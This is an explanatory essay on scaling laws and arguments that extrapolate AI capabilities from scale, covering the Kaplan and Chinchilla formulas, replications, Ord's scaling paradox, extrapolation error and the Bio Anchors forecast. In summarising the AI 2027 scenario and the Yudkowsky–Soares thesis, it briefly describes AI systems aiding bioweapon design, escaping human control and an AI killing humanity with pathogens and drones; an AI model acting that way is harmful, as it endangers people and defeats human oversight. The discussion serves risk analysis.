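# Extrapolating AI Capabilities from Scale: Risk Arguments and the Evidence on Diminishing Returns

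## The argument from scale and the quantities it uses

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2019, the companies that build them have made each generation far bigger than the last, and the bigger models have mostly been better. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely count to five, while GPT-4, released in 2023, outscored most high-school students on college entrance exams. Some people who argue that AI is dangerous extrapolate from this record. They start with what present systems can do, assume that larger systems will be proportionally better, and conclude that AI will soon design a lethal virus or run factories that mass-produce drones.

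Whether this works depends on what "larger" measures and what "in proportion" means, and people use both expressions loosely.

### What grows when a model grows

A language model is in effect one very large formula. The adjustable numbers in it are called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. The model's input and output are made of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In the first and broadest stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes a vast collection of text, most of it from the internet, and at every point assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, gives the example of a model that,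 early in training, outputs "you" when given "Pleased to meet". Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for answers or actions that succeed.

Pretraining aims to lower the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model gives the true token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*. This error is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when *p* is 1.

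Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *AI 2027* gives the same figure.

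The rule also shows why "ten times bigger" is ambiguous. A developer who wants ten times the parameters and ten times the text needs a hundred times the compute. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024) notes that developers following the standard recipe increase parameters and text by the same factor. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore allows only about 32 times the parameters.

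The worry is about models' abilities rather than their loss, and researchers compare abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The MATH benchmark consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. GPT-3 solved about 5% of them when the benchmark came out in 2021, and Aschenbrenner reports that recent models solved over 90% by 2024. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot keep growing in proportion to another quantity for long.

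### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from scale runs like this:

1. A present system can do some task X. It can answer graduate-level questions about viruses, say, or write software that steers a drone.
2. By a certain date, developers will have built a successor *k* times as large.
3. Ability grows in proportion to size, so the successor will be *k* times as able.
4. Designing a lethal virus, or mass-producing drones, takes less than *k* times the ability that X takes.
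5. So AI will be able to do those things by that date.

Step 2 is a forecast about money, chips and electricity that one can check against construction plans. People usually leave step 4 unstated. It requires knowing how hard the dangerous task is on the same scale as the easy one, and it treats answering questions as equivalent to getting results in a laboratory or a factory, though these are different abilities. Step 3 is the inference from scale itself, and people call at least three different versions of it "linear".

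Here *A* is ability, *N* is the number of parameters, *C* is training compute and *t* is time in years. The proportional claim is *A* = *aN*, so doubling the parameters doubles ability. The per-tenfold claim is *A* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*, so every tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points. Its graph is a straight line only if the compute axis is logarithmic, with 1, 10 and 100 equally spaced. The per-year claim is *A* = *a* + *ct*, so ability rises by the same number of points every year, whatever causes the increase.

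In a hypothetical example, a model scores 10 on a scale with no upper limit, and its developers enlarge it tenfold three times. They keep the training text the same, so parameters and compute rise together. The score rises 10 points with each enlargement under the per-tenfold claim and 5 points a year under the per-year claim.

| Claim | Start | 10× larger | 100× larger | 1,000× larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
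| Ability proportional to parameters | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fixed gain per tenfold of compute | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fixed gain per year, one tenfold every two years | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fixed gain per year, one tenfold every four years | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The first two rows end 250 times apart. (If the developer enlarged the text along with the parameters, a thousandfold increase in compute would bring the first row only to about 316, which is still eight times the second.)

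The second row shows diminishing returns and steady progress at once. The first ten points required nine times the original model's compute on top of what the developer had already used, the next ten required ninety times, and the ten after that nine hundred. But as long as the developer keeps multiplying compute by ten on schedule, the score rises by the same amount at every step. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore doesn't establish that progress will slow, and steady progress may still require rapidly growing amounts of compute.

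The per-tenfold and per-year claims agree only while compute grows at a constant rate. If it grows by *g* factors of ten a year, then *c* = *bg*, and the second and third rows match. When compute budgets stop growing by a constant factor each year, the per-tenfold claim can stay true while the per-year claim fails. For the fourth row to hold, something besides compute, such as better training methods, has to make up the difference.

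How much step 4 matters also depends on the choice of claim. Suppose nobody knows whether the dangerous task needs a score of 35 or 350. Under the proportional claim, this uncertainty hardly affects the date, because the first enlargement passes 35 and the second passes 350. Under the per-tenfold claim, the third enlargement passes 35, but reaching 350 would take 34 tenfold increases, which no economy could pay for. An argument whose evidence supports the per-tenfold claim therefore gives little basis for predicting the date, even if it is stated with the confidence that the proportional claim would justify.

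A more basic problem with the proportional claim is that "a thousand times as able" only means something if ability can be measured on a scale, as length can. As far as anyone knows, no such scale exists for skill at virology.

### What the prominent texts claim

Aschenbrenner comes closest to arguing from scale alone. He counts orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in "effective compute", which is the compute actually used multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute counts as one order of magnitude. He estimates that compute and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year. He adds a third kind of gain, "unhobbling", such as letting a model write out its reasoning or use a web browser, but does not try to measure these gains on the same scale.

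He counts 4.5 to 6 tenfold increases from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects another 3 to 6 in the four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, or a factor of 100,000. He predicts this will produce another jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the distance from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. The proportional claim would instead imply a model 100,000 times as able as GPT-4. His prediction uses the per-tenfold claim, that each tenfold increase adds an equal step in capability, and he gets his dates by multiplying that step by the number of tenfold increases per year.

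He does not think the yearly rate will last. Spending on a single computing cluster can grow from a million dollars to a trillion only once, and designers can specialise chips for AI only once, so he expects tenfold increases to come several times more slowly after the early 2030s. He also warns that developers are running out of internet text and sees "a very real chance things stall out".

The argument's weak point is its use of school ages to measure AI capabilities. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with human intelligence difficult and flawed, and he chose the levels to fit models that already existed. Counting tenfold increases cannot show that the next five will improve capabilities as much as the last five did, or that the level above "smart high-schooler" is "expert who can do AI research". Those judgements need evidence about the models' abilities.

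He uses the counting to predict models that can do the work of AI researchers. He then supposes that the equivalent of 100 million such researchers compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one, producing superintelligence, a system far beyond any human. In his account, only this superintelligence designs new biological weapons, commands drone swarms and builds factories that build more factories. He suggests in a footnote that this jump to superintelligence may come before extreme biological threats from AI, because AI research is easier to automate than laboratory biology.

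*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 200 times the figure given for GPT-4, and could offer "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". *AI 2027* attributes this ability to the model's expert knowledge of every field and its ability to browse the web, and gives no calculation linking it to the 200-fold increase in compute. In July 2027 outside testers find that a smaller and cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, is alarmingly good at guiding amateurs through designing a bioweapon. By the end of 2028 AI-run industrial zones produce a million robots a month. Insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers follow in 2029, and in 2030 an AI releases a dozen engineered pathogens and uses drones to kill the survivors.

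Kokotajlo and colleagues say that for 2025 and 2026 they relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" through compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, which combines the per-tenfold and per-year claims. From 2027 on they use neither. By then AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and they speed up its algorithmic progress tenfold by June 2027 and about fiftyfold by September. In June the company puts its compute into continuous reinforcement learning rather than new giant training runs. The million robots, the drones and the pathogens all come later, when progress in the scenario depends on automated research rather than sheer size. Readers therefore have to assess the claim about automated research whether or not they accept the straight lines. Alexander, one of the co-authors, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario is agnostic about whether an early bioterrorist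 gets a small boost from a marginal model.

The main thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not depend on any of the three claims. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), the thesis is that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. In their online supplement, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are not sure language models are the shortest path to superintelligence, and that they discuss these models because the approach currently works. If language models stopped improving tomorrow, the thesis would be unaffected, though it might feel less urgent.

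Other statements of the case have the same structure. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays out the standard argument to look for flaws in it. The version she criticises begins "If superhuman AI systems are built" and makes no use of scale. *Set Sail For Fail?* goes further and judges models of the GPT-3 kind "most likely safe to scale", although it also argues that advanced AI, once it arrives, would be dangerous because of its speed, memory and good planning, even without new physics or runaway self-improvement. In these arguments, scale affects at most when the danger arrives.

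Sceptics use the per-tenfold claim too. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, argues that models need exponentially growing data for linear gains in performance. It adds that if developers have already used a tenth of all books and web pages, the remaining nine tenths can bring only a small improvement. In the table's terms, using the rest of the text would be one more tenfold increase and would yield one more step. Aschenbrenner would agree about the shape of the curve, but he differs from the essay on how much a step is worth and how many are left. A commenter on the essay adds that a scaling curve describes one training method, so it doesn't limit what a better method could do with the same text. People learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that better methods exist.

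### Where the strict version does occur

None of these writers holds that ability grows in proportion to parameters, and it is hard to find a serious author who does. The idea appears mostly in images and loose phrasing. Before GPT-4 came out, an image circulated on social media showing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters as a small dot and its successor's rumoured 100 trillion as a huge disc. Viewers were meant to take the disc's size as a measure of intelligence. Popular retellings of Aschenbrenner sometimes say that a model's intelligence is "proportional" to its effective compute, then predict that a thousandfold increase will bring about as much improvement as the last few years did. That prediction assumes a similar gain from each tenfold increase in compute, which is a different claim from proportionality.

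Extrapolating from size can also give forecasts that are much too low. The researchers who released MATH in 2021 warned, in a passage that Aschenbrenner quotes, that adding budget and parameters would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning if trends continued. About a year later, Google's Minerva solved half the problems. GPT-3 had solved 5%, and Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, was three times as large, so a forecast in strict proportion to parameters would have been about 15%. Minerva also had extra training on mathematical text and used a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem.

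## How prediction error falls with parameters, data and compute

Researchers have measured how loss depends on scale across many orders of magnitude, but nobody has done the same for ability. Loss therefore provides the cleanest test of the claim that gains are proportional to scale, and loss does not fall in proportion. Doubling the parameters or the training text lowers it by only a few percent, and some loss remains however large the model becomes.

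### The power laws of 2020

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss each one reached. The losses followed power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The law for parameters, which applies when text and training time are plentiful, is

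*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

where *N*₀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³ that depends on how the developer cuts text into tokens. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a cut of about 5%. Multiplying *N* by ten cuts the loss by 16%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076) times as many parameters, which is roughly 9,000.

The exponent for text is 0.095, so halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as many tokens. The exponent for compute is 0.050 when the developer splits the compute in the best way between a bigger model and more text, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

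If a model has a loss of 3, making it ten times larger would lower the loss to about 2.5, and two more tenfold increases would lower it to about 2.1 and then 1.8. Each increase cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion, so the absolute reductions slowly shrink.

As Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, a pure power law can't hold forever, because it eventually predicts a loss near zero and no model can predict text perfectly. They also noticed that their compute and data laws conflict at large enough scale, because their recipe for using compute efficiently adds text so slowly that the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10¹² parameters, 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in the first two, and suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of how unpredictable text is.

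The recipe was to spend most new compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Size gets the larger share even though the exponent for text is larger. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a bigger model needs fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach a given loss. Developers followed the recipe. DeepMind trained its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, on about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on slightly fewer.

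### A floor and two shortfalls

Two years later a DeepMind team found that the recipe was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with three parts:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is again the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

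*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. After "the coin came up", the best any predictor can do is give "heads" and "tails" half the probability each, for a loss of 0.69 whichever word follows. The parameter term *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that a model with *N* parameters would have even after perfect training. The data term *B*/*D*^β is the further loss from training on only *D* tokens. The total loss is the sum of these three terms, so shrinking one does not change the other two.

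The exponents can change. Theory for some simple cases suggests values of about a half, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future training methods should try to raise the ones they measured.

Training compute is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. The formula can be used to calculate the split between the two that minimizes prediction error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this split in three ways, and all three implied that, as compute increases, parameters and text should grow by roughly the same factor.

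Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier team's different answer partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and which developers lower gradually over a run. The 2020 experiments used one schedule for all models. The loss measured partway through a long run, before the learning rate has come down, is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. Many of the 2020 models were also very small. According to *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), Porian and colleagues later reproduced both teams' results by changing the learning-rate schedule, a few other training settings and which parameters they counted.

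### Chinchilla against Gopher

The new analysis implied that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

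The formula explains why Gopher has a higher prediction error than Chinchilla despite being larger. Gopher's parameter term is 0.052 and Chinchilla's is 0.083, so Gopher's extra size lowers its error by 0.03. But Gopher was trained on less text. Its data term is 0.251 and Chinchilla's is 0.163, so the difference in data raises Gopher's error by 0.09. At Gopher's size, adding parameters reduces error only slightly.

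Some of the margin has other causes. Chinchilla also used a newer version of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, stored the parameters more precisely during training, and split text slightly differently. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the changes in algorithm and precision on a 680-million-parameter model and found that these changes helped by themselves. In a smaller but cleaner comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, they trained one model of about the size their analysis recommended, 2.8 billion parameters, and one of about the size the 2020 recipe recommended, 4.7 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

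### What the refit changed

The advice to grow text and parameters together has held up better than the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a graph. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to 240 of these points, they got

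*L* = 1.82 + 514.0/*N*^0.35 + 2115.2/*D*^0.37

The original constants fit the recovered points badly. They also imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, in line with the 2022 paper's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original margins of error were also far too small. The team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to estimate the best split as precisely as the paper stated, and it had made fewer than 500.

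The refit has weaknesses too. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unusually high losses. Including those runs raises the floor from 1.82 to 1.89 and multiplies *B* by six, with a very large margin of error, although the best ratio only rises to about 26. The researchers also acknowledge that the original graph may contain a plotting error.

Later work supports the practical advice. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 paper can be interpreted as giving three different parameter counts for each model, which differ by up to 15%. Using one count rather than another barely changes the fitted law or the best ratio of training data to parameters. The main results also held when the researchers deliberately distorted the counts by sizable amounts.

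### Ten times the parameters

If a developer made Chinchilla ten times larger, from 70 to 700 billion parameters, and trained it on the same text, training would take ten times the compute. This is the purest case of "larger" in the argument from scale.

| Constants and model | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 constants, 70 billion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
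| 2022 constants, 700 billion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 |
| Refit, 70 billion | 1.820 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 1.970 |
| Refit, 700 billion | 1.820 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 1.925 |

Either way, the loss falls by about 0.045, or 2.3%. The parameter term more than halves, but it was already small, and the floor and the data term don't change. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would lower the loss by only about 0.08.

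The two sets of constants give similar gains for this step but different gains for the alternatives. If the developer instead keeps the model at 70 billion parameters and trains it on ten times the text, which also takes ten times the compute, the 2022 constants give a gain of 0.078, much better than adding parameters. The refit gives 0.039, slightly worse than adding parameters. Under the refit, the best of the simple options is to multiply both model size and text by about 3.2, for a gain of 0.051. The 2022 constants therefore imply that text is the scarce ingredient, while the refit implies that size and text matter about equally, even though both were fitted to the same few hundred training runs.

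We can't tell from the formula whether 0.045 is a little or a lot. Chinchilla's loss is 0.057 lower than Gopher's by the 2022 constants and only 0.020 lower by the refit, yet Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. Small differences in loss can go with noticeable differences in ability, and how the two relate is a separate question.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the 2020 law to argue that scaling works badly. He defines accuracy as the inverse of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Because loss falls as the 0.050 (1/20th) power of compute, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. The text needed grows as the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as the 13th. In the 2020 graph, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes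 a million times the compute. Ord notes that computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but the exponent of 20 depends on how he measures accuracy, and other measures are just as reasonable. A model with a loss of 6 typically gives the true next token a probability of one in 400, which rises to one in 20 at a loss of 3. Ord calls this a doubling of accuracy, but measured by that probability it is a twentyfold improvement.

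The floor causes more trouble for his measure, because it makes any further progress look small. With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla scores 1/1.94, or 0.52, and a perfect predictor of text would score 1/1.69, or 0.59. The perfect predictor would continue a half-finished proof or a laboratory report as well as possible, yet it scores only 15% higher than a language model from 2022, or 8% higher with the refit.

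An alternative is to measure error as the distance between a model's loss and the floor. If the developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the Chinchilla formula makes this distance inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β). The exponent is 0.154 with the 2022 constants and 0.180 with the refit. Halving the distance then takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times with the refit, instead of a million times. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. By this measure, each generation's extra compute was enough to remove roughly half of the avoidable error.

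Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that distance from the floor would be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a large improvement in quality. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports experiments in which fitting a power law without a floor could make the estimated exponent less than half as large as it should be.

A weakness of this measure is that nobody can observe the floor. The estimates of 1.69 and 1.82 differ by 0.13, almost three times the gain from a tenfold larger model in the worked example. Returns look much less extreme on this measure than on Ord's, but they still diminish, because compute grows steeply, as roughly the sixth power of the result.

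Ord says that the Chinchilla results make things worse, because the 2022 graph of lowest loss against compute bends away from a straight line, and so costs rise even faster than a power law. For raw loss that is true. It is also what a floor would produce. Leon Lang, in his *Shortform*, a series of brief posts, makes the point that a curve which flattens towards a floor can become perfectly straight once one subtracts the floor. A commenter replied that researchers nearly always include a floor in their fits, so it shouldn't mislead anyone. That is fair for people who use the formulas, but Ord was reading the graph. (The floor may not explain all of the bend. Hoffmann and colleagues found that small models and large ones gave somewhat different projections, and left the reason to future work.)

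Ord calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but he doesn't conclude that progress is about to stop. He says progress has been impressive per year but not per dollar. Developers could tolerate poor returns because they had so much room to increase spending. He adds that a small gain in quality may be worth a great deal of money, so returns on investment could hold up even where further spending reduces loss by less and less.

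### When diminishing returns would be news

The best answer to this kind of argument came slightly before Ord's essay, in November 2024, when the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to the economist Scott Sumner in the comments under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. Sumner had argued that a person who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks won't learn ten times as much from another hundred, and that language models probably face the same problem. He cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

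In his note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern agreed that returns diminish but denied that this was news: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." Developers had measured the decline and used the measurements to plan their models. The record supports him, since Kaplan and colleagues stated in 2020 that power laws mean diminishing returns. Gwern argued that only a result worse than the power law had predicted would matter.

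To apply this test to the worked example, suppose the developer of the 700-billion-parameter model had used the refit to predict a loss of 1.925. If the final loss is 1.925, returns have diminished as predicted, and the developer has no new reason to expect a slowdown. If it is 1.96, most of the expected gain is missing and something has gone wrong.

The reports about Orion were too vague to apply the test. Gwern listed several possible explanations. Training might have failed partway, or the model might have finished training but predicted text less well than it should have. It might not have been much bigger than GPT-4, in which case modest gains were to be expected. Or it might have predicted text as well as planned without doing better on benchmarks, or done better on benchmarks without users finding it more useful. Lang similarly separates the meanings of "scaling breaks down". Only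 a line that still bends after the floor is subtracted counts against the scaling law itself. The law still holds if abilities stop improving while loss keeps falling, or if they improve too slowly to be worth the money.

A steep cost curve can therefore be useful for planning. Lu (2026) likewise observes in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. But Gwern's test is reliable only to the extent that the predicted curve is accurate.

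### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Scaling curves sometimes predict the loss of larger models very accurately. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a Chinchilla-type formula to models that process particle-collision data instead of text. It fits the formula using only runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trains five larger models to test it, the largest with 113 times as much compute. Every prediction was within 1% of the measured loss, and the average error was 0.26%.

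A one percent error in predicted loss is larger than it sounds, at least if the figure carries over to language models. For Chinchilla, it would be about 0.02, nearly half of the improvement from the tenfold larger model. Most of a language model's loss can't be reduced, so a prediction can easily be nearly right about the total and still be well off about the part that can improve.

Developers often extrapolate by more than a factor of 113. A commenter on Lang's posts calculated that Hoffmann and colleagues extended their fits about 200-fold in compute to choose Chinchilla's size. For Llama 3, Meta extrapolated about 4,000-fold, from experiments of at most 10²² FLOP to a model of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's fit also gave an optimal ratio of about 41 tokens per parameter at that scale, twice Chinchilla's. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far a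 fit can safely be extrapolated. Only 13 of the papers involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most of the papers that reported the number of data points in their fits had fewer than 50.

Errors grow with distance from the data because a small error in an exponent compounds with each tenfold increase in scale. Besiroglu and colleagues give each of their exponents a standard error, or typical uncertainty, of 0.02. If the parameter exponent is wrong by that much, the predicted parameter term is off by about 5% after one tenfold increase beyond the data and by about 26% after five. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulated runs, where the range of plausible forecasts widens steadily with distance on a logarithmic scale. That simulation assumes the floor is known, and having to estimate it adds more uncertainty.

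*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that how an error in one measured loss affects the forecast also depends on where the measurement falls in the range. An error in the middle shifts the whole line slightly, while an error at either end tilts it, so the forecast gets worse the further it extrapolates. This is a problem for developers because the largest test run, at one end of the range, is usually the most expensive to repeat.

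The errors described so far could go in either direction, but *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a case where the usual power law was too optimistic. It trained models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on text of mixed quality, some of it repeated, and extrapolated the fits to models of up to 7 billion parameters. The usual law predicted lower losses than the larger models reached, and the gap grew with compute. A law that also accounted for quality and repetition did better. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla constants to runs that made less than one full pass through the text, so those constants offer little guidance to a developer who has to reuse text.

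Many researchers follow the Chinchilla advice too closely and train all their test models at one ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a bad way to fit the formula. If there are always 20 times as many tokens as parameters, the parameter term and the data term shrink together as the models grow. When their exponents are nearly equal, as 0.35 and 0.37 are, researchers can estimate the sum of the two terms from these runs but learn almost nothing about how much each contributes.

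Suppose two researchers fit the same set of runs, all at 20 tokens per parameter, and both use an exponent of 0.36 for each term. They agree that the prediction error of a model of Chinchilla's size is 0.15 above the floor. The first attributes 0.10 of this to too few parameters and 0.05 to too little text, and the second does the reverse. Their formulas match on every run they have and will match on any larger run at the same ratio. But if the developer makes the model ten times bigger and keeps the text the same, the first predicts that the error will fall by 0.056 and the second predicts 0.028. They can't determine from their data which prediction is right.

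Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models to check this. They compared fits to runs with widely varied model sizes and amounts of text against fits to runs with fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. The varied runs gave better predictions for models used in neither fit in 97.3% of comparisons. They also devised a test for whether a set of training runs covers enough different ratios, and 13 of 24 published designs failed it. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passes because its ratios ranged from less than 0.1 to 341 tokens per parameter. The size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain, because most of the failures were fairly mild and the largest model in the experiments had only 77 million parameters.

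This weakness matters for the argument from scale. Even a poorly designed fit can do well at forecasting results if developers keep increasing model size and training text together. But once new text becomes hard to find, the question is what more parameters alone will achieve, and two formulas that fit the same runs equally well can give answers that differ by a factor of two.

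## Why parameter count is a poor guide to ability

The Chinchilla formula predicts a model's loss from its parameter count and the amount of data it was trained on. Forecasters have often used parameter count alone because it is easy to understand and developers used to publish it. Two influential forecasts of the early 2020s relied on it in different ways. One greatly overestimated GPT-4's size, and the other predicted transformative AI around 2050, later than most forecasters now expect.

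### The 100-trillion rumour

The figure behind the social-media image of a small dot and a huge disc came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the AI chip maker Cerebras. In August 2021 he said in Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. Feldman had a product to promote, and VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) reported the same month that Cerebras could now support "brain-scale" networks of that size.

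The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a later newsletter article on how the rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters spread, acknowledges that its own writer had put the figure in a headline in September 2021. The success of ChatGPT then brought the rumour a large audience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the figure in an interview with The Verge, according to Landian News' *GPT-4 has 100 trillion parameters?*. OpenAI has never disclosed the real number. *GPT-4 specs 1 trillion parameters*, an online discussion, mentions a press report of one trillion and a commenter's estimate of 400 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute. If either is right, the rumoured figure was at least a hundred times too high.

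Even if the rumour had been true, we could have inferred little from it about GPT-4's abilities. Suppose OpenAI had trained a 100-trillion-parameter model on the 300 billion tokens it used for GPT-3. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula, the model's loss would be 0.126 above the floor. Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and more text, is 0.150 above it. So 1,400 times the parameters would lower the total loss by only about 1%, because extra parameters can't make up for missing text. With the original 2022 constants, the larger model would do slightly worse than Chinchilla. Nobody has tested the formula at anything like this size.

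At 20 tokens per parameter, the giant model would need 2 quadrillion tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 60,000 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

### Bio Anchors

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra (2020) asked when a developer would be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she looked for clues in biology.

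Her main approach started from the human brain, which she estimated performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allowed an AI system ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second. She then converted this into a parameter count. Neural networks typically performed between 1 and 100 operations per parameter for each input, and she thought they would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Dividing 10¹⁶ by the resulting range gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central figure was 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion, which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and three times the rumoured parameter count of GPT-4.

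Cotra needed the parameter count to estimate how much training data the model would require. Her formula was

training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

Here *F* is the computation per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *KP*^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with *P* parameters, with *K* and α estimated from past experiments. *H* is the "effective horizon", how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting a word and years for running a company. *H* was the biggest uncertainty. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, short horizons gave about 10³² FLOP and long ones about 10³⁷.

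Cotra gave this family of estimates 65% of the weight. She split the rest between other approaches, such as counting all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution (about 10⁴¹ FLOP), and the possibility that every estimate was too low. After adding forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms, she got a median date of 2052, with about an 8% chance before 2030.

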